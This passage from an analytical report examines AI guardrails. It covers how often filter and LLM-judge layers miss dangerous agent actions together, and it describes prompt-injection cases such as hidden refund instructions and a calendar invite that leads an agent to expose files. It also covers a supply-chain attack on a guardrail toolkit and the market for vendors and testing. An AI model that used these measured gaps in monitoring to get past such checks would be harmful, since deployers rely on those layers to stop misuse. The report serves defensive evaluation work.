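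*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often such checks fail together. It tested a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four large models acting as judges on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of those judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

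Yang also calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two independent filters count as 2 layers, and the pair above that lets 6% through counts as 1.2. Yang's two judges count as 1.3, and the rules combined with one judge count as about 2.

The two judges with the 5.2% joint miss rate came from the same company, but pairing judges from different companies did not help much. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek together counted as 1.26 layers.

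Sometimes a judge referred an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. OpenAI's judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of them if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The first figure applies only if the deployer has people who will review the referrals in time.

A layer can also improve without improving the combination. Yang added an extra pack of rules for cloud systems, and the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. But when the rules worked alongside three judges, the combination let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught every additional action that the pack caught. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product misses a fifth fewer actions, even to a customer whose other layers already catch them.

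A judge can change without the customer's knowledge, too. Yang requested one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests, and usually only the log showed the switch. Versions can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but wrongly flagged 76. Part of the difference may come from how Yang submitted the requests, since an earlier run recorded as the older version wrongly flagged only six harmless actions.

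The results for the rules are encouraging, but the test actions came from the project that makes the rules, which had used some of those actions to improve them. The rules missed 52.9% of a group of mainly cloud and software-supply actions that the default rules weren't designed for. On a set of risky commands from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped more with the judges' misses. The test also used fixed actions, and determined attackers generally succeed more often than fixed tests suggest.

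### Why filters fail together

Many vendors train their filters on the same public collections of attacks, so an attack unlike any in those collections is new to all of their filters.

Filters can also share a base model, the general model that a maker trains further to produce its filter. NVIDIA's guard model in Young's test and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B both build on Meta's Llama 3.1. A deployer using both would have two suppliers but only one base model. Datta and Rajasekar note that most small classifiers for malicious prompts build on mid-sized models such as DistilBERT and DeBERTa.

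Even unrelated filters will sometimes fail together, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how one measures it. The cause of the rest is unclear. When both layers miss the same attack, it may also be hard to prove which one caused the loss.

### False positives add up

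If any one filter can block a message, each extra filter makes it more likely that a harmless message is refused. Two independent filters that each have a false positive rate of 0.5% together block almost 1% of harmless messages. The deployer with a million requests a day would get nearly 10,000 false alarms instead of 5,000. Ten such filters would produce almost 49,000. The total is lower if the filters often flag the same harmless messages, but then they probably often miss the same attacks too.

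Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven protections around a small free model. They estimated from tests of the individual layers that the stack would wrongly refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. They had set four of the layers to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, but those thresholds may not suit prompts that look a little suspicious.

Most of the seven layers did little to stop attacks. In the main test, 74% of attacks succeeded without protection. A guard model alone reduced this to 3%, another layer reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A deployer who kept only the guard model would have lost little protection against that attack and avoided the extra refusals. But the guard model let through 19% of a second kind of attack, so its effectiveness depended on the attack.

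### Filters and permission limits

Clever wording can defeat a filter but not a permission limit, such as the kettle shop's cap on refunds. The limit can still fail if the shop makes a mistake in the rule, or if a theft is small enough to fit within it. It can also block a legitimate refund, such as £45 owed to a customer for a £40 kettle and its delivery.

Such limits matter more for agents, because filters seem to be weaker there. Mozilla.ai tested free guard models on agent tasks in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found that some showed promise against prompt injection, but that there were critical gaps in detecting when an agent's tool calls had gone wrong.

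*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares a guardrail with permission checks. The experiment asked a very small free model to summarise a text containing a hidden instruction to call a tool. The guardrail was extra wording in the model's prompt, a much cruder protection than a vendor's filter. It only reduced the estimated chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed from 99.8% to 99.5%. In a simulation, two designs that checked permissions outside the model reduced that chance to 30.7% and 7.7%. These two figures stayed the same when measured rates replaced the assumed rates at which the model is fooled. However, the experiment did not test the permission checks with a real model, so the figures illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

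Yang didn't test permission limits either, since the rules in that study matched patterns in text. The case for combining filters with limits therefore rests mainly on how they work. The combination should help a lot against large thefts and the use of forbidden tools, but little against harmful answers, because a chatbot that only writes text needs no special permission to write something dangerous.

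If one gateway runs both the filter and the permission check, any request that bypasses the gateway skips both. The shop would be safer if the refund system itself enforced the limit.

### When the guardrail is the way in

An added guardrail can also fail in ways that create a new danger. In 13.6% of its responses in Young's test, an NVIDIA guard model answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. An IBM guard model did so in 11.1% of its responses. The user would not normally see the answer, because the deployer's software reads only the verdict. But an answer contains no verdict, so the guardrail fails if the software lets the message through by default. If the software displays or stores the guard model's text, the guardrail also becomes a source of harmful content.

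Attackers also target the software around a filter, because it often runs on machines that hold passwords and keys. Guardrails AI is a free Python toolkit for adding checks to AI applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of it on PyPI, the public site for downloading Python software, according to *CVE-2026-45758* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

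The malicious version stole credentials and used them to spread to every other package it could reach, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a record in a public database of such incidents. It was part of a wider attack on open-source software. Gurucul, a security vendor, cites the project's advisory in reporting that the attack began when the attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub access token to start automated processes in several of the project's code repositories.

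The attacker didn't need to get a prompt past a filter. A programmer who installed the toolkit that evening to make an application safer could have had the company's cloud credentials stolen, even if every check in the toolkit worked perfectly. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems, but that doesn't show what the malicious version took from users' machines. They told anyone who had installed the malicious version to replace every credential the machine could access and to check their GitHub accounts for unauthorised changes.

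## Can buyers tell good protection from bad?

A buyer usually knows much less about a guardrail than its vendor does. The vendor can test the product against thousands of attacks before selling it, while the buyer sees a demonstration and some test scores, often the vendor's own. Buyers can learn more by running their own tests, but a careful test may cost a small company more than the guardrail does.

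### How hidden quality drives out good products

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, where a lemon is a bad car. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and buyers offer even less.

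In Akerlof's model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both sides could gain from every sale. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality p or lower, whose average quality is p/2. Buyers value the average car at 0.75p, which is less than its price. Above a price of 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. As a result, no one buys a car at any price.

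Suppose half of the guardrail products on sale are worth $200,000 a year to a buyer and the other half are worth $40,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $120,000. If a good product costs $150,000 a year to supply, its maker loses at least $30,000 on each sale and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only bad products remain, and pay at most $40,000. They no longer overpay, but they can't get a good product that would be worth $50,000 a year more to them than it costs to supply.

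The example assumes that buyers know the mix of products, care only about average value and have no other evidence of quality. The outcome would change if at least 69% of the products were good, because the average value would then reach $150,000 and the good ones could stay in the market. The example also treats the whole $150,000 as a cost the vendor can avoid by leaving. But much of the cost of a real guardrail is research that the vendor has already paid for, and a startup can sell at a loss while its investors' money lasts. Good products might therefore disappear slowly, or just stop improving.

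### What can keep good products on sale

Buyers need some evidence of quality, but it doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose every good product passes a trial and a quarter of the bad ones pass too. Then four out of five products that pass are good, so a buyer can pay up to $168,000 for one, and the good vendor stays. If half of the bad products pass, a product that passes is worth only about $147,000 on average, and the good vendor still leaves.

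Vendors can make a trial less informative by choosing which results to publish. If a bad product has a 25% chance of passing each trial, and its vendor can run three and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 58%. A product with a pass would then be worth about $141,000 on average. So a buyer needs to know how many trials the product went through as well as whether it passed one.

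A warranty can also separate good products from bad. Suppose a serious attack gets past a good product in 5% of years and a bad one in 50%. A promise to pay $400,000 in each such year would cost the good vendor an average of $20,000 a year and the bad vendor $200,000. The bad vendor would pay out everything it earned even if it charged the full price of a good product. A warranty works this way only if the vendor and buyer can agree on whether the product failed, which can be hard when an attack passes through several protections.

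Reputation helps most when buyers notice failures. The kettle shop will probably notice a missing £900, but it may never learn that its agent leaked a customer list. Even when it notices a failure, other buyers won't learn of it unless the shop tells someone.

When sellers can cheaply prove their quality, Akerlof's result can reverse. The best vendor publishes its results, and buyers assume that the vendors who don't publish are worse. The best of those vendors then has a reason to publish too, and so on down the market. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor, who says the outcome depends on "whether or not there is a credible disclosure mechanism" and on what disclosure costs. AI guardrails don't yet have a widely accepted test that would make disclosure credible, so a buyer can't conclude much when a vendor publishes nothing.

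### Evidence from older security products

The security expert Bruce Schneier applied Akerlof's argument to security products in 2007. He recalled that more than a hundred firewalls had once competed, and said the winners were easy to set up and use but not the most secure. Ian Grigg, who worked on the security of digital payments, objected in 2008 that sellers often don't know how good their products are either. This seems plausible for guardrails, since a vendor may never hear about the attacks its filter misses. If he is right, buyers still couldn't reward the better product, so vendors would have little reason to spend money on improving theirs.

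Large companies could plausibly learn which products work, because they employ security specialists and regularly renew their security contracts. Firewalls offer a partial check on this, because companies have bought them for decades. In 2025, the testing company NSS Labs examined seven leading firewalls for the nonprofit CyberRatings.org, and their security effectiveness scores ranged from 46.37% to 99.59% (Inside Cybersecurity, *NSS Labs issues whitepapers on enterprise AI governance, launches testing initiative*, 2026).

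Experienced buyers had therefore not driven the weak products out of the market. Akerlof's most extreme result, in which weak products drive out strong ones, had not occurred either. The range may exaggerate the difference in everyday protection, because NSS Labs gives a lot of weight to tricks that disguise an attack. It does so because one successful trick can let in a whole class of attacks, as its *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) explains.

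Publishing the results prompted Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet to fix the faults and ask for new tests. Both companies' ratings rose from "Caution" on 5 November 2025 to "Recommended" by 25 November.

### Vendors that win their own tests

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues compared their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and the AI security vendor Lakera. They took 1,018 prompts labelled harmful from eight public collections and judged 166 of them harmless in practice. DKnownAI Guard came first on both of the study's measures.

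| Product | Harmful prompts caught, out of 852 | Harmless prompts allowed, out of 166 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 | 150 |
| Lakera Guard | 812 | 145 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 | 149 |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 | 142 |

DKnownAI correctly classified ten more harmful prompts than Lakera and one more harmless prompt than Amazon. Labelling a few prompts differently could have changed the order. Li and colleagues say they relabelled the prompts before running the products, which makes it harder to fit the labels to the results. But the same company built the product and decided what counted as harmful, so its labels are likely to agree with its product more often than an outsider's would.

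The thresholds also differed. The test counted a prompt as blocked by Microsoft's filter at any severity above zero, but counted Lakera's detections only when Lakera's confidence was high. A stricter threshold for Microsoft would probably have reduced its false positives, and a looser one for Lakera might have caught more attacks. Readers can see this only because Li and colleagues published their settings, which many vendors don't do.

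Other vendors also promote tests they win. DeepKeep (2026) announced a benchmark study in which its guardrail detected prompt injection and personal data across languages better than rivals from Meta, NVIDIA and other companies. The result may be right, but vendors have little reason to publish tests they lose, so such announcements together will make every product look like the best.

### Firms that sell both the test and the remedy

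Lasso Security and Pillar Security both sell red-teaming and runtime protection, according to the Agent Security Index. F5, which sells software for running and protecting applications, offers a guardrail and publishes leaderboards of how secure different models are. Cisco publishes a similar ranking and sells protection for AI systems. A low score for a model gives its users a reason to buy a guardrail from the company that published the score.

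The word "independent" can mislead buyers when the tester is also a security vendor. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) describes its ranking of more than 100 agents as independent, but Adversa AI is an AI security company. It is independent of the agents' makers, but it still has an interest in persuading readers that agents are dangerous. A vendor's tests can still be right, and vendors often know the attacks best.

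Specialist testers have a commercial interest too. When Mindgard (2026) launched a service that tests guardrails against realistic attacks, it argued that independent evidence of how well guardrails worked was lacking. That view has good support, but Mindgard also benefits if buyers believe it. A buyer can reduce this conflict of interest by hiring a tester that will not also sell fixes for the problems it finds.

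### Licence terms that restrict testing

A vendor's licence terms can stop customers from publishing their test results for its product. For example, Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus products, forbade customers to publish reviews without its consent, and cited this rule when it protested a magazine's unfavourable review of its firewall in 1999. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the clause. The ruling didn't end such restrictions elsewhere, so a buyer should check the contract before sharing test results with other companies. Large buyers may be able to negotiate the right to share them.

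### Analysts with vendors as customers

Research firms such as Gartner rank security vendors and advise companies on what to buy. Gartner also sells research and advice to the vendors. Palo Alto Networks advertises a June 2026 Gartner report that calls it "the Company to Beat" in AI security platforms. The advertisement includes Gartner's disclaimer that its publications are opinions and that it doesn't endorse any vendor.

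An analyst firm that earns money from vendors has a reason to keep them happy, but it would also lose business if buyers stopped trusting its rankings. NetScout, a network monitoring company, sued Gartner in 2014, alleging that vendors had to buy Gartner's services to rank well. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because the law protected the disputed statements as opinion, so the case did not establish whether payments affect rankings. Analyst rankings also usually cover sales, strategy and product range as well as quality, and a vendor can do well on these even if its filter misses many attacks.

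### What buyers can test themselves

A deployer can measure a guardrail's false positives by running it on a copy of its own customer traffic for a few weeks with blocking switched off. In 100,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 500 alarms, enough to show large differences between products.

The same traffic may contain only about ten attacks, so the deployer has to add test attacks of its own. For example, the kettle shop could hide refund instructions in old courier emails. If it plants 100 of these and a product catches them all, the product's true miss rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 3%.

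To compare two products fairly, the deployer can adjust each threshold until both flag the same share of harmless messages, say 0.5%, and then count the attacks each one misses. Without this step, a product can look better because its vendor set it to block more. A vendor that quotes a miss rate should also state the threshold and the false positive rate it produces. Model developers' figures can be just as hard to compare. Yellow's *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all measured prompt injection differently.

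The deployer should also keep some attacks private. If the guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test message and may be able to train on it unless the contract forbids this. Attacks held back until the final round better show how the product handles new ones. In Young's results, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57 points on new prompts, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by 6.5. A small drop isn't enough by itself to show that a guardrail is good, because a model that does badly on both familiar and new prompts will also have one.

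Finally, the deployer has to repeat the test, because a vendor can update its filter or change the model behind it without telling customers. Rerunning the same attacks and harmless messages every month will show whether the product now handles them worse. The deployer also needs new attacks, since the vendor may have fixed only the old ones.

Suppose a thorough comparison costs $50,000 in staff time. That is a quarter of the price of a $200,000 contract, but almost as much as the retailer with ten million requests a month would pay for a year of Amazon's content filter. Twenty retailers could split the cost and pay $2,500 each, but each would rather read the results without paying. This is one reason independent laboratories tend to seek funding from vendors.

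### Independent laboratories in 2026

At least two commercial laboratories, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, have published methods for testing AI guardrails, but neither appears to have published a comparison of the products by early December 2026. All 17 guardrails in the Agent Security Index still carry the label "Lab: pending".

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) names 18 products that the laboratory considered testing, including those of Google, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare. It describes 24 attack scenarios and eight scenarios that check for false positives, such as a request to summarise a long contract. SecureIQLab planned to use the vendors' recommended default settings and publish its results on 20 July. It excluded standalone firewalls for agents and their tools, so the results would not cover some of the newest products.

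SecureIQLab gives a product full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, and 25% for logging it without blocking it. A product that blocks and logs 80 of 100 attacks and only logs the other 20 would score 85%. A product that blocks all 100 without a useful log would score 75%, although it stops more attacks. A buyer who mainly wants attacks stopped needs the separate blocking and logging results as well as the total.

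SecureIQLab says it funded this test itself and that taking part doesn't affect a vendor's score. But vendors can pay to use their results in marketing, and only those with good results are likely to do so. A vendor can also ask to withdraw after seeing its preliminary results if it has one of three permitted reasons, such as the product not yet being on general sale. The report would then list the product as "Tested, not published", so buyers would at least know that a result existed. The laboratory also awards badges for vendors to display. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* names the four categories as Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer, and a buyer couldn't tell from any of these names that a product had done badly.

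SecureIQLab has tested at least one guardrail separately. F5 (2026) announced that its product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. The announcement gives no false positive rate, and a filter that blocked every message would have scored 100%. The product stopped 99.33% of prompt injections in this test but 95% in another SecureIQLab test, in which F5's web firewall was added. The miss rate was more than seven times as high in the second test, so a single percentage, even from a respectable laboratory, is not enough to predict how a product will do elsewhere.

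NSS Labs released its testing method in April 2026. It plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without showing vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare. It will test each product on the features its maker documents, and doesn't aim to name a single winner. This is fairer to specialised products, but a buyer comparing two results will have to check that they cover the same features.

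*NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported NSS Labs' white paper on guardrail testing. The firewall results suggest that NSS Labs is willing to embarrass large vendors, but it should still disclose who pays for each test. Its June test of Zscaler's web security service shows what a more useful report might contain. NSS Labs reported that the product stopped 4,807 of 4,873 malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate ones, and it offered the full report free.

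Buyers can also consult GuardBench, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built to test guard models on 40 data sets. No guardrail vendor designed the benchmark, which removes one conflict of interest. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's models took six of the top ten places. But only five of the data sets were new, so some makers may already have trained their models on the other 35.

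### Action against false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive product claims. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said the tool scored only 53% on general-purpose text in independent testing. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the tool on academic writing and then sold it for much wider use. The settlement required the company to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims.

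A guardrail vendor could make a similar mistake by advertising a score on public jailbreak prompts as the product's protection against all attacks. The score might be accurate for those prompts and still mislead a shop whose main danger is instructions hidden in courier emails.

In November 2024 the FTC also took action against Evolv Technologies, whose AI scanners schools used to look for weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners could tell weapons from harmless belongings, and that they had missed weapons and flagged harmless items. The settlement barred Evolv from making such misrepresentations and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

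The contracts covered by that settlement dated from April 2022 to June 2023, so some schools had used the scanners for more than two years before they could cancel. The threat of a case may discourage the boldest claims, but the case itself comes too late to help a buyer choose. The threat also does little to stop a vendor from publishing a true result from a test that happened to suit its product.

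## Why are larger companies buying the startups?

A deployer that can't tell which guardrail is best may take the one its existing security supplier offers. Large suppliers therefore have a strong reason to own a guardrail, and buying a startup is usually faster than building a guardrail themselves. The research firm Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such purchases by security companies within 18 months in 2024 and 2025, for a total of more than $2.5 billion. Model developers and makers of AI applications have since bought startups too.

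### The main deals

In this table, a disclosed price is one that the buyer published. Reported and estimated prices come from journalists and analysts.

| Announced | Buyer | Startup | Price | Status of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Estimated |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Reported |
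| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Estimated |
| June 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | Unknown | |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Estimated |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Estimated |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Disclosed |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $190 million | Disclosed |
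| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Reported |
| February 2026 | Proofpoint | Acuvity | Unknown | |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Unknown | |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Unknown | |
| September 2026 | Harvey | Guardrails AI | Unknown | |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Unknown | |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million together | Reported |
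| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million, plus shares to retain staff | Disclosed |

The estimated prices may be far off. Check Point gave no price when it agreed to buy Lakera, and CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* cited an estimate of $300 million. That is more than 50% higher than the roughly $190 million in net cash that Check Point later reported paying. The two figures may not cover the same things, since net cash normally excludes the cash that came with the company, and a deal can also include shares for employees.

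These deals are a small share of the security industry's mergers and acquisitions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports 426 in 2025. Thirteen of them involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

### What each kind of buyer wanted

Security platforms, the large companies that sell many security products together, made most of the purchases. They usually wanted to add AI protection to something their customers already had. According to Forrester, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence to check customers' models, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI to launch a new product, Prisma AIRS. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, which already monitored laptops and servers for signs of attack, bought startups that could monitor the use of AI as well. Check Point wanted Lakera's filters for models and agents, and CTech reported that it also planned to turn Lakera's Zurich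 office into its research centre for AI security.

Buyers often needed more than one acquisition. CrowdStrike had owned Pangea for about a year when it agreed to buy two more startups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Fiddler tests agents before launch and filters their inputs and outputs afterwards, while Dreadnode simulates attacks on agents. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, says Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of the price, or almost $400 million. CrowdStrike plans to feed Dreadnode's findings into Falcon Guardian, its product for finding and checking a company's agents.

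Two other security companies had narrower aims. Proofpoint, best known for email security, bought Acuvity to cover the use of AI at work. Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, bought Invariant Labs and gained both a product and a group of researchers for its new laboratory. Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* describes the startup's software, which enforced rules on agents and scanned their tools for weaknesses. Invariant's researchers had also named two of the attacks that such scanners look for, "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pulls".

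Model developers have bought less. OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's red-teaming tools for Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the deal as part of an effort to reduce risks for corporate customers. Investors had valued Promptfoo at a reported $86 million in July 2025, making it smaller than most of the startups whose prices are known. OpenAI said it would keep improving the free version of Promptfoo.

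Accounts differ on whether Anthropic bought Opaque Systems or hired its team. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an acquisition. Opaque's technology lets an AI system work on sensitive data while the computer's hardware keeps that data hidden from others. This could help Anthropic sell to hospitals and banks, but it isn't a guardrail, because an agent that can read a customer list can still leak it after a prompt injection.

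Application and tool companies seem to want protection mainly for their own products. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, bought Guardrails AI four months after an attacker published a malicious version of the startup's free toolkit. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey, said the startup's founders and team would join Harvey's product and engineering staff. Anaconda distributes software for programming in Python, much of it for data science and AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports that the company bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance functions to its platform.

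### Why a startup can be worth more to a platform

A startup has to win each customer separately, while a platform already has thousands. Suppose a startup sells its guardrail to 50 customers for $200,000 a year each, which brings in $10 million a year. A platform with 8,000 customers could sell the same guardrail at half the price to only 5% of them and bring in $40 million. The platform can therefore offer the startup's owners more than the business would be worth on its own and still expect to profit.

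Palo Alto Networks' sales offer some evidence that this works. Its Prisma AIRS product passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, within four quarters of going on general sale. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), none of the company's earlier products had grown as fast. The figure doesn't show how much of the revenue came from Protect AI's technology. It may also depend on how the company divides the price of a bundle among its products.

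Selling products together can raise revenue even when it wins no new customers. Suppose two customers each need a firewall and an AI filter. The first would pay up to $100,000 for the firewall and $20,000 for the filter, and the second would pay up to $60,000 for each.

| What the platform sells | Best price | Who buys | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall alone | $60,000 | Both | $120,000 |
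| Filter alone | $60,000 | The second customer | $60,000 |
| Firewall and filter as a bundle | $120,000 | Both | $240,000 |

The bundle earns $240,000, compared with $180,000 from separate sales, because the customers value the individual products differently but would pay the same total for the bundle. The first customer now has a filter it would not have bought at $60,000, so an outside vendor has to persuade that customer to pay for a second one.

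Contract renewals are a convenient time to offer a bundle, because the customer is already negotiating with the platform and has already approved it as a supplier. If the platform adds its filter for $50,000 a year and an outside vendor charges $200,000 for a better one, the customer has to believe the better filter is worth at least $150,000 more. With so little independent testing, many customers will find that hard to justify. The platform then has less reason to improve its filter, since the filter's quality isn't why customers choose the package.

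A platform may also buy a startup to protect the revenue it already has. Forrester says acquirers wanted above all to avoid being "the only major player without an AI security story". Suppose 100 customers, each paying $1 million a year, might leave for a rival that offers AI protection. A $200 million purchase that keeps them could pay for itself even if the new product never makes a profit. This fear can spread quickly because each purchase makes the remaining companies look further behind. Four of the deals in the table came in September 2025.

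The startups also have reasons to sell. Their investors want a return, and Forrester mentions pressure on security budgets and the growing number of national rules about where companies keep data and staff. A vendor with 50 employees can't easily open an office in every country that requires one.

### F5's purchase of Zenity

On 3 December 2026 F5 agreed to buy Zenity, whose product identifies each AI agent's purpose, what it can access and what it is doing. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, reports F5's argument that the two companies' products have opposite weaknesses. F5's product can block a request as it crosses the network, but it can't determine whether the agent was supposed to make it. Zenity's has more information about the agent, but it can block an action only where the software running the agent allows it.

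In F5's example, an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation leads an agent to expose files it has permission to open, although no single step breaks a rule. F5 says its products and Zenity's together could block the instruction and still let the agent handle the invitation. Customers cannot test this yet because the companies have not combined their products.

F5 also plans to train Zenity's detection models on data from the traffic F5 handles, and to use Zenity's information about each agent to help F5's products recognise normal behaviour. A startup with few customers would take much longer to collect as much traffic data. The extra data should help most against attacks that resemble earlier ones.

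F5 is paying about $700 million for Zenity on a "cash-free, debt-free" basis, according to InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), a summary of F5's filing with the US securities regulator. That price excludes Zenity's cash and debts, and a buyer normally pays extra for any cash it takes over. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) puts the price at $900 million, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* also estimates about $900 million, or nearly $1 billion including shares meant to retain staff. Zenity had raised $125 million in August, so payment for leftover cash could explain some of the difference. Retention shares could explain more, if Globes counted them.

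Investors valued Zenity at $500 million in August, according to Globes, so F5's price is 40% higher after less than four months. The increase may be larger. If the $500 million included the $125 million that investors had just put in, they valued the business itself at about $375 million, and F5 is paying 87% more than that.

**Financing and earnings.** F5 will borrow up to $500 million to buy Zenity and pay the rest from its own cash. The agreement has no financing condition, so F5 can't withdraw just because the loan falls through. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings for fiscal 2027 from $18.00–18.30 a share to $17.25–17.55, a fall of 4.1% at the midpoint. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that F5 expects its profit margin to start growing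 again in fiscal 2029. By contrast, when F5 bought CalypsoAI in 2025, it expected no material effect on its results.

**Revenue.** F5 expects Zenity to contribute about $20 million in revenue in fiscal 2027. That covers only six to nine months, because F5 expects the deal to close between January and March and its fiscal year ends on 30 September. The $700 million price is therefore about 35 times the revenue expected for part of a year. Any full-year estimate based on the $20 million would be a guess, because a young company's sales can change a lot within a year.

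F5's purchase of Zenity makes sense only if F5 can sell Zenity's product to many more companies. Zenity has more than 50 enterprise customers, according to KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition*, which cites the trade publication GovInfoSecurity. That puts the price at up to $14 million per customer. A customer paying $1 million a year would take up to 14 years to cover its share, even if serving it cost nothing. F5 forecasts that Zenity will add at least one percentage point to F5's revenue growth in each of fiscal 2028 and 2029.

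F5 is also paying for people. Zenity has about 260 employees, including more than 30 threat researchers, so the price is about $2.7 million per employee. The extra shares for staff suggest that F5 thinks the product would be worth much less if the people who built it left.

### What deployers gain and lose

If a deployer's security platform vendor buys a guardrail startup, the deployer may no longer have to connect a separate product to its other systems. It could manage the guardrail from the same screen as its firewall and search one set of logs when something goes wrong. The kettle shop could trace a £900 refund from the courier's email to the payment without asking two suppliers for their records.

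These benefits take time. Forrester expects AI security startups to be easier to integrate than many other acquisitions because they are small and have few products, but it warns customers not to expect everything on the first day. F5 has bought CalypsoAI for filters and SurePath AI for controls on employees' use of AI. Its AI Security Platform covers discovery, testing and protection, according to Security World Market's *F5 acquires SurePath AI and launches AI security platform*. KBY Technologies still advises F5's customers to expect separate screens and licences until F5 can apply a single policy to models, users and agents.

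A supplier with a large owner is also less likely to run out of money, but the owner may lose interest in a particular product. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which owned the free filter LLM Guard, a year before the filter's developers archived it in July 2026. The purchase may not have caused this, but it didn't protect the filter's users. GovInfoSecurity reports that F5 will keep selling Zenity separately. KBY Technologies did not find that promise in F5's press release, so a customer who depends on Zenity being sold separately should ask for the promise in the contract.

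Deployers may lose a neutral supplier. An independent vendor gains by working with every model and cloud service its customers use, while a vendor with a parent company may have to favour the parent's products. Zenity's software reportedly feeds into the risk scores that Microsoft gives to agents, and F5 competes with Microsoft in security. According to KBY Technologies, the analyst firm Futurum considers it unclear how Microsoft will respond. Promptfoo is in a similar position because its tools test models from OpenAI's competitors. A company that competes with Harvey might hesitate to build on Guardrails AI's toolkit, even if the software has not changed.

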